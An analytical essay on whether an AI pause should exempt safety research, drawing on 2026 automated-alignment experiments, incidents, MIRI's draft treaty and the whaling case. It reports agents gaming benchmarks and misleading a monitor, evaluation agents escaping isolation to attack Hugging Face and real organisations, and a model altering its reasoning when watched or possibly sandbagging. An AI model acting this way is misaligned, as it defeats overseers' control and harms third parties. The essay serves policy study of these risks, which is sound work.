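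The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the published research, and then five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it where the others could read and build on it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

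Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so they could not score well by improving on only one. The scoring program also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

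The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers ran the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models also did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, when agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not carry over to others.

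For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) submitted 30 ideas. Each person had up to eight hours and had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

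The comparison favored the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues did not treat it as a direct comparison. They concluded that AI can produce promising methods on a scale that people cannot match, and that people can then refine them.

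The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000. 150 rounds of training at 30 minutes each would take about 75 hours on one processor. These estimates leave out scoring and apply to small models, but they suggest that an exemption for this kind of research need not allow enormous amounts of computing power.

The result most relevant to a developer in a pause comes from a smaller test at the end of the study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received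 some training on alignment-related data, and the test measured only the ten failures.

This test weakens one reason for exempting the newest model. An older model did the work, so a developer might get useful research done without using the paused model as a researcher. But the experiment still involved retraining the paused model and testing the result, so a rule that let researchers talk to the model but not change its weights would have prevented it.

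The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but others had built training data that imitated a benchmark or had tried to mislead the monitor. The researchers excluded all 39, and none was the method they reported for any failure. They checked for cheating after each run and noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

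They also acknowledged that the benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that they had not tested whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods could have damaged abilities that they did not measure, and more experienced people at a leading developer, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas. The later version of the paper has a narrower and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

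### Open-ended research

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each paper then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

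One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and more for experiments. They read the literature, fixed problems with their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help on the engineering.

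Both papers were rejected. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The graders thought the experiments were poorly motivated and the conclusions did not follow from them. But they found the literature reviews impressive and some minor results interesting, and said the agents had started with hypotheses much like the graders' own.

The agents then dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests that could not settle the matter. On the personas question, the agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats to their conclusions instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for running models unspent.

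Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. Before the study, most of the collaborators they surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents did not.

The main agents in both this study and the August experiment ran on Opus 4.8, so a better model does not explain the difference in results. Among other things that varied between the tests, the August agents competed with ideas that people had developed in at most eight hours, while Kirgis and colleagues compared theirs with months of work. But the results fit the explanation that these agents were good at searching for a method when a program could check whether it worked, and poor at deciding what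 to investigate and when to give up on an idea. Newer models may be better at these decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

### Problems these results do not reach

Some alignment problems have no reliable score, such as how to supervise a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do, or how to get a model to reveal what it knows when its answers may be misleading. The agents that trained a strong model under a weaker one's supervision worked on a version of the first problem, but their researchers could measure how well the strong model performed, which people supervising a superintelligence may be unable to do.

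In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research done by AI on problems like these could go wrong even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was aligned. Deciding when a pause can end depends largely on how developers could check such work.

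Agents also lack a measurable target when a failure is new or very rare, because someone first has to discover it and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict failures before they appear, and automatically turning a few examples of bad behaviour into a full evaluation. Until such tools work, discovering these failures will depend on people and agents examining the newest model, as it did when OpenAI's staff found the failures in its long-task model.

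Other failures may show up only when an agent works for days. An agent can try hundreds of fixes if each takes 30 minutes to test, but far fewer if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would be a reason to hold capability back while alignment research continues, and not to expect AI labour to complete that research quickly.

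The 2026 experiments therefore give more support to an exemption for studying and retraining a paused model than to one for using it as a researcher. Older models can already search for fixes to known failures, so the case for using the newest model depends on its being able to do alignment research that they cannot, especially on problems with no score to measure progress. OpenAI's 2023 plan and Carlsmith's argument both rest on the hope that some model will be able to do this, but the experiments do not show that one can.

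## The case against an exemption

The experiments with automated researchers measured how much useful work a model can do, but did not establish whether it is safe to let the model do it. Most opponents of an exemption think alignment research is worth doing, but object to running the most capable models for it, to relying on what those models produce, or to letting a company decide which of its own work counts as safety research. Some also think the hardest problems will take years of human thought, however much AI labour a developer adds.

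### Safety tests that reached real systems

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 began in safety evaluations, which almost any research exemption would cover. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

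METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

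Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause. His letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says an internal review at Meta had also found that its models had escaped the company's control.

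In the July attack, the agents ended up in control of the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He made the argument in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. On this view, a developer that stops training and release but exempts evaluation leaves open the route by which its agents got out.

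One reply is that the tests provoked the behaviour. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commentator called vogel who makes this argument. Vogel accepts that the breakouts show what a malicious user could do with these models, but doubts that they show what the models want. Vogel compares a hacking test to locking a violent drinker in a liquor shop and then remarking on the violence, and says the same models avoid such situations in ordinary use.

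That reply does not cover every incident. OpenAI's models had their message board during months of training. The long-task model misbehaved while staff were using it internally, and the agent that got around network restrictions in September was in a training run. The incidents are therefore a reason not to run very capable agents for any purpose without reliable isolation and monitoring. A company that barred safety research while its engineers kept using the model would lose its testers and still face most of the risk. Hacking evaluations are riskier than most other tests, so a developer could reasonably leave them out of an exemption until it has shown that its test environment is secure.

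A model that stays in use during a pause could also be stolen. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of the model leaking or being stolen. Thieves might then race ahead with less care than the company that had stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks a company has at least some chance of protecting a model it uses only internally, but probably no chance of protecting one that runs on several commercial cloud platforms from a determined state. Barring safety researchers from using the model would help a little, since fewer machines would hold the weights. But the weights would still exist, and some of the exempt work would be meant to protect them.

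### Whether to trust an AI researcher

Unlike breaking into another company's systems, misleading alignment research by an agent may leave no evidence, and the agent's developer may act on the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of the large computer clusters that developers use. He was willing to consider an exemption for models trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated the ban. He also wrote that hearing of OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do its alignment research should be enough to make a sensible person panic.

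His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since set out two main arguments against relying on AIs to do alignment research, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). First, the earliest AIs with general human-level ability may not be able to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence quickly. More capable AIs would have a better chance, but building them increases the risk of catastrophe. Second, the AIs doing the research must either be aligned already or do useful work under control despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely on its face, and that developers would struggle to know whether they had achieved either. They accept that the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible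 gamble.

Events in 2026 strengthened the point about knowing whether a model is safe. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in his third lecture that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe.

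People may also lose the ability to follow the work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that humans will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to review AI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman, according to Reed (2026). In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194* noted a finding that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Such a result could mean that a model lacks the ability or that it is holding back, and a developer that cannot tell which should be slow to rely on the model as a researcher.

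MIRI's argument is strongest if AI gains the ability to do useful alignment research and the ability to cause a catastrophe at the same time, which may not happen. Opus 4.8 did useful alignment work in the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, and nobody suggested that it could overpower its developers. But its agents had scores to improve, and MIRI is mainly concerned with problems that have no score.

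The argument also has less force against studying a paused model than against relying on its work. An evaluator who measures how often a model deceives users does not have to trust the model's conclusions. But the model may have detected the test, in which case the measurement may understate the risk.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty based on their reasoning, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

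| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below the computation used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost a total of about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would have to keep any larger group of chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but nobody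 can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft does not ban safety research, and developers could go on running existing models. The head of the agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could allow a training run above the upper limit, under supervision. Either the United States or China could veto it. Developers would therefore need officials to approve exceptions case by case and could not exempt their own safety work, which is far stricter than Anthropic's 14-day rule.

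Much alignment research would need no permission on grounds of scale. Retraining a small model to be more honest, for example, takes very little compute by the standards of this treaty. If the August experiment ran on H100s, it would take about 5,600 of its 30-minute training runs to reach the lower limit, more than three times as many as the agents' methods needed.

The draft treaty also restricts research by subject, and this could cover some safety work. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that leads to more capable general models, because better algorithms would let a developer build the same model with less computing power. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers training algorithms, data generation and other ways of changing a model's weights, but not prompting. A new technique for training a model to be honest would fall within that definition,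 whatever its purpose. So even under this treaty, someone would have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

Scher and colleagues also reject a surgical pause and want to stop well before anyone trains a dangerous system. They argue that governments must control inference as well as training once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running or can substantially automate AI development. Their draft concentrates on training because they wrote it in 2025 and hoped to act before such models existed. If Anthropic's models are now close to the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration, the same reasoning would support limits on internal use, enforced by more invasive inspections.

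The draft's main weakness is that nobody has agreed to it. Its writers admit that the political will does not exist, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the agreement as an example in May. A treaty that stopped all dangerous training for decades would leave plenty of time for slow alignment research on existing models. A company that has paused by itself for six weeks cannot count on having that time, because its rivals may not wait.

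### What a paused company stands to gain

Under an exemption, a developer could stop releasing its new models but still use them for safety research. It would lose some revenue but keep the models, the staff and the computing power, and it could continue any project that it could describe as safety research. The people who choose how to describe the projects know what the company needs, and many own shares in it. Outsiders who see no new releases may conclude that the company has stopped development, while its lead over competitors grows in private.

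Companies are under strong pressure to relabel capability research as safety research. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic relabelled capability research during the pauses of 2026, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding any.

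*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* concerns a related problem, secret violation of a pause. It consists of selected parts of a Discord conversation between its author, who had advocated pausing, and antra, a main contributor to a group called Anima Labs. The author calls the conversation casual and not especially rigorous. The two exchanged opinions and did not collect any data.

Antra thinks the plan of doing the science during a pause is a "pipe dream", for four reasons:

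- The reward for breaking the pause would be enormous, for people and for AIs.
- Violations would be hard to contain. A state gains little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about, whereas AI is useful even when its owner keeps it secret.
- Politics would make it almost impossible to lift a pause once it was in place. Developers could foresee this, which would give them another reason to cheat.
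- A pause would set AIs and people against each other, and that might rule out some ways of aligning AI.

Antra doubts governments could restrict the training of new models for more than three or four years before someone defected. Research on better algorithms needs less computing power than large training runs, and antra thinks few outsiders attempt it now because they expect the leading companies to get there first. If those companies had to stop, others would have a reason to try.

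The author became less supportive of a fast pause and now prefers that lawmakers draft careful rules in advance, possibly including a pause, to use when an incident creates the political will. Some readers were not persuaded. One replied that nobody can hide a data centre that draws several gigawatts, and that companies refusing to cooperate at all worried them more than companies cheating in secret. Another thought that a ban on training that still allowed models to run was already doomed, and that allowing some training would be even harder to police.

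Most of antra's reasons count against any pause, with or without an exemption. An exemption might weaken the first reason, because a developer that can still do valuable work with its best model gives up less by complying. The reader's point about data centres does not help much with relabelling, because exempt research happens in a known data centre, on chips that an inspector may already be watching. The inspector would still need to find out why the researchers are running the model.

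Relabelling capability research as safety research also matters more when a pause is binding. A company that pauses voluntarily and wants to resume capability research can simply end the pause, with some damage to its reputation. Under a law or an agreement with rivals, it would have to break the rules or find a loophole, and the exemption is the obvious one. An exemption that did little harm in the voluntary pauses of 2026 could therefore become a serious weakness in the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants legislators to adopt.

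Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, has a different objection, which would apply even if every company described its work honestly. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he told Shapira that he supports a pause and would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about extinction than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI, which better alignment would make more useful to them. His objection does not extend to evaluation or red-teaming, which can reveal reasons not to build or release a system.

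### Problems that may take years

The case for automated alignment research assumes that more labour means faster progress. That is true of work that many researchers can do at once, such as testing 50 ways to reduce sycophancy, but not of work in which a person must understand each step before the next can begin.

If a research programme contains S years of human thought that must happen in sequence, and P years of other work that AI speeds up k times, the whole takes

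time = S + P ÷ k

Suppose an alignment research programme would take ten years without AI, including four years of sequential work that AI can't speed up. If AI did the rest ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years, and even a hundredfold speed-up would only reduce that to about 4.1. Nobody knows how much sequential time alignment research needs. If it needs years, a pause of a few months would be too short even with an exemption.

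Scher and colleagues reach a similar view about time, though they do not use this formula. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions could include the alignment field having a years-long record of solving the problems it sets itself. A field cannot build that record in a few months, however many agents it uses.

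In November 2026, Christiano called for developers to slow down immediately. He gave three lectures from 9 to 11 November and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November, speaking for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation. He estimated about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year without a deliberate slowdown. He put the risk of losing control of AI in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He has called such numbers subjective opinions.

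*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Mowshowitz's summary of the interview adds alignment to the conditions and says that developers should concentrate on security and alignment in the meantime. Christiano wants to start now, rather than wait for the last safe moment, because companies may need to stop later, at a more dangerous point, and at present they could not do so without someone stealing the model.

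Christiano does not seem to have said whether researchers could keep using the most capable models during this pause. His other views suggest that he would allow some use. He names algorithmic progress as the thing to stop. Patel reports that he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution. It would be odd to hold that hope and forbid AI from working on alignment. But he also says that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and he calls the available fixes "promising but partial". He could therefore allow research use and still want strict conditions on it.

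Theoretical alignment research is also evidence against the idea that hard theory must wait for people. The Alignment Research Center works on a theoretical approach to alignment, as a backup in case today's methods fail. Christiano says AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and Drake Thomas of Anthropic would use a slowdown partly to put large amounts of AI labour into projects like the Center's (Mowshowitz). If models can produce long chains of theoretical reasoning, S may be smaller than MIRI fears.

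Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Someone still has to decide whether a theorem about alignment applies to real models, and the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues were weakest at this kind of judgement. The possibility of a long sequential stage is a reason to keep a pause in force after AI researchers report success, but little reason to forbid the research.

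### Safety research with older models only

A middle position would let safety research continue during a pause, but only with models older and weaker than the paused one. Rodriguez similarly says that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow while researchers kept studying today's models. MIRI's draft treaty, which caps further training, would have much the same effect for models that predate it.

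This rule's main attraction is that it is simpler than a research exemption, because any use of the paused model is a violation and an inspector doesn't have to judge why someone ran it. Nobody could gain access to the newest model by relabelling their work as safety research, and researchers would rely on systems whose faults they have had longer to learn. Those systems would still be capable assistants, if Sonnet 5's work in the August experiment is a guide.

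Older models are not necessarily safe. Opus 4.7, one of the models involved in Anthropic's breaches, predates the Opus 4.8 that later researchers used as their assistant. Developers can also make an old model more capable with further training, so MIRI's draft limits that separately. A rule would therefore have to define "older" by tested ability, not just by date.

A larger doubt is whether lessons from a weak model apply to a strong one. One reader in the discussion under *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* supports a pause in which researchers develop a technique on one model, then test it on stronger ones up to a fixed ceiling. The reader asks whether two to five years of experiments with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could have produced techniques that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If not, the reader would have almost no hope of aligning superintelligence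 at the first attempt. Antra, who works on alignment, warns in the conversation that laboratory results can be extremely misleading about how complex systems behave in the world.

Nobody has tested whether older models would be enough for safety research, but events in 2026 give some reason for doubt. Researchers limited to older models would probably have missed the failures of OpenAI's long-task model. Older models would work well for developing new tests and fixes for known problems, but poorly for finding out what has changed in newer models.

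Research on older models also cannot settle whether the paused model is safe. Unless the developer plans to abandon that model, a rule that allows research only on older models needs at least one exception, for the people who evaluate and repair the paused one.

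## Telling safety research from capability research

Whether a pause lets safety researchers use the newest model or only older ones, someone has to decide which research counts as safety research. This is difficult because some safety research also makes models more capable, an effect called spillover. For example, training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it more honest and also better at programming.

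A rule could sort projects by one of four tests:

- **Purpose:** a project qualifies if its researchers intend it to make AI safer.
- **Activity:** a project qualifies if it belongs to a list of permitted kinds of work, such as red-teaming.
- **Effect:** a project qualifies if it does not make models measurably more capable.
- **Product:** a project qualifies if nothing it produces (weights, data or training methods) goes into the next model.

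A developer can apply the purpose and activity tests before work starts. The effect and product tests depend on how the work turns out.

### Stated purpose

Anthropic based its 14-day rule on purpose, forbidding the use of a new model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. A rule based on purpose is short, and researchers usually know why they are running an experiment. It also allows safety work that nobody foresaw. Nobody would have listed in advance the failures that OpenAI's staff found in its long-task model, but evaluating them was plainly safety research.

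The weakness of judging research by its purpose is that one project can have two purposes. Suppose a team wants to know why a model loses track of its instructions during a task that lasts for days. This is a safety problem, because a model that forgets its limits may break them, and a commercial problem, because customers want long tasks finished properly. The team could truthfully give either reason, so a developer can get the project exempted by giving the safety one.

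Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability research for itself, though Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it. The blog's author runs coding agents every day under a file of written rules, and one agent twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. The author concluded that written rules are only requests and that software has to enforce them. Software can block access to a model, but it can't enforce a rule about motives.

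A written purpose still has some value because others can compare it with what the team did. The International Court of Justice made this kind of comparison in a dispute about whaling.

### The whaling judgment

In 1982 the commission that runs the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the convention's other rules do not apply to those whales.

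Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA, the following season. JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales every year. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not scientific research under the exemption.

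According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges first considered whether the whaling programme involved scientific research. They then considered whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

The judges declined to define scientific research, and they did not accept four criteria that Australia had taken from one of its experts. They did not rule on whether Japan's aims were important or its methods were the best available. They held that the test did not depend on what individual officials intended. The programme would not lose its exemption because officials had other motives or because Japan sold the meat. But the scientific aims had to justify the scale of the killing by themselves, and Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the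 research.

The judges then compared the plan with the catch:

| Species | Yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06; about 450 in each of several later seasons; 170 in 2010–11; 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan killed fewer whales than it had planned, and the shortfall counted against it in court. For years it had missed its targets without changing them or its research aims, and it told the court that it could get meaningful results from a much smaller catch. If that was true, the research had never needed such large targets.

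Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The new programme's aims overlapped considerably with the old one's, yet the minke target had roughly doubled. The judges found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. JARPA II had no end date, and after it had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's stated aims. The court accepted that the work could broadly count as scientific research, but ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not "for purposes of" such research. It ordered Japan to revoke them.

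An assessor could judge an AI project in the same way. Running the paused model corresponds to killing a whale, so the assessor would ask whether the team had considered using an older model. The amount of computing power corresponds to the catch target. The training that Chen and colleagues' agents did for each alignment failure would take about 75 hours on one graphics processor. A team that asked for 1,000 processors for a month to do similar work on a similar model would be requesting nearly 10,000 times as much computing power, and would have to explain why. The assessor could also look at what the team wrote. If, after three months, a project on deception has produced several improvements to the training code but no findings about deception, its design does not fit its aim.

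The International Court of Justice's treatment of whale meat sales in its 2014 judgment on Japan's research whaling is a useful comparison for spillover. By the court's reasoning, a safety project would not lose its exemption because it also produced something useful, but a developer could not enlarge the project to get more of that by-product.

The precedent has weaknesses. Scale is a good guide to the purpose of whaling because every extra whale is worth money, but a cheap AI experiment can lead to a large improvement in training. A well-designed alignment project could pass the court's test and still make the next model much more capable. The court case was also slow. Australia filed it in May 2010 and the court ruled in March 2014, more than eight years after JARPA II began. A waiting period of 14 or even 90 days would be far too short for such a case, so an assessor would have to apply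 the standard when a project starts and again while it runs. Japan also kept whaling after it lost. It began a redesigned Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### A list of permitted activities

A pause could exempt a list of research types, such as evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring, security work and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and bar everything else. Staff would know before starting a project whether it is allowed, and outsiders could check it against the list without examining anyone's motives. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach to medium-sized training runs, which could use only approved techniques.

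Safety researchers and capability researchers do many of the same things. A safety team tests a model's programming ability to find out whether the model is dangerous, and a training team runs the same test after each change to find out whether the change worked. If a list of exempt research says only "evaluation", the training team can carry on. A narrower entry, such as one round of testing on each finished model, would stop this, but it would also stop a safety team from retesting a model after finding something odd. A list also goes out of date, and a developer that helps write it can choose broad names for the work it cares about most.

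In June 2026, Anthropic tried to sort customers' requests, though not its own research, by activity. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company planned to give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", without telling the user. The newsletter inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. Critics said the limits would hinder academics who wanted to test the model or do public-interest research. Anthropic soon backed down after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

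Much of the anger was about the secrecy, so the episode is only partial evidence against sorting by activity. But the academics' complaint would also apply to an open version, because a request for help with training code looks much the same whether it comes from a rival company or from someone studying bias.

One of the critics, Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed distinguishing between developers rather than kinds of research. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the company with the top-ranked model to agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. He said that the frontier would then not advance, "by definition", but it still could, because the leader could keep working with its older models and a rival could use the best model to overtake it. Under Howard's rule, only the leader would have to decide which of its projects were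 work on frontier AI. On a strict reading, alignment research on its newest model would count.

### Measured effect on capability

The effect test ignores what a project is called. A developer trains one model with the new technique and another without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares them on tests of general ability:

spillover = capability score with the technique − capability score without it

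The project qualifies if the difference is below a small limit. In principle this is the most direct test, since it measures what a pause is supposed to prevent.

The best-known attempt to measure how far safety and capability overlap dates from 2024. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied benchmarks that people use to measure safety, and calculated how closely each one tracks general ability. They did this in three steps:

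1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's position on this combination became its capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.
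3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near that figure measures little that a capability benchmark doesn't. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

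| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by criteria based on human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
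| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A developer can raise its score on the benchmarks at the top of the table by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and note that it can happen without intent to mislead. For example, Google DeepMind and other developers have cited one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators included that part only for comparison and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

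Whether a project counts as safety or capability research can depend on the measure used. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right on about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues compared two common calibration metrics across models and found that one had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy and the other 95.5%. A developer could therefore make a calibration project pass or fail by choosing the metric.

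These figures show that more capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but not whether a project that raises a model's TruthfulQA score also makes it more capable, so they do not measure spillover as the formula above defines it. A low correlation also does not rule out spillover from a project. For example, a team might reduce sycophancy by inventing a better reinforcement learning method, which the company could then use for any purpose.

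The figures are more useful for deciding which safety work most needs protecting during a pause. In this sample, more capable models were more sycophantic, so ordinary progress would probably not have fixed sycophancy without deliberate work. General improvements would have fixed much of the problem that TruthfulQA measures. However, the models ranged from tiny open models to Mixtral 8x22B, all far below the 2026 frontier, and the correlations may have changed since.

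Chen and colleagues used a scoring program to disqualify methods that significantly reduced general ability. An effect test for a pause would need the same measurements, but with a limit on increases in ability.

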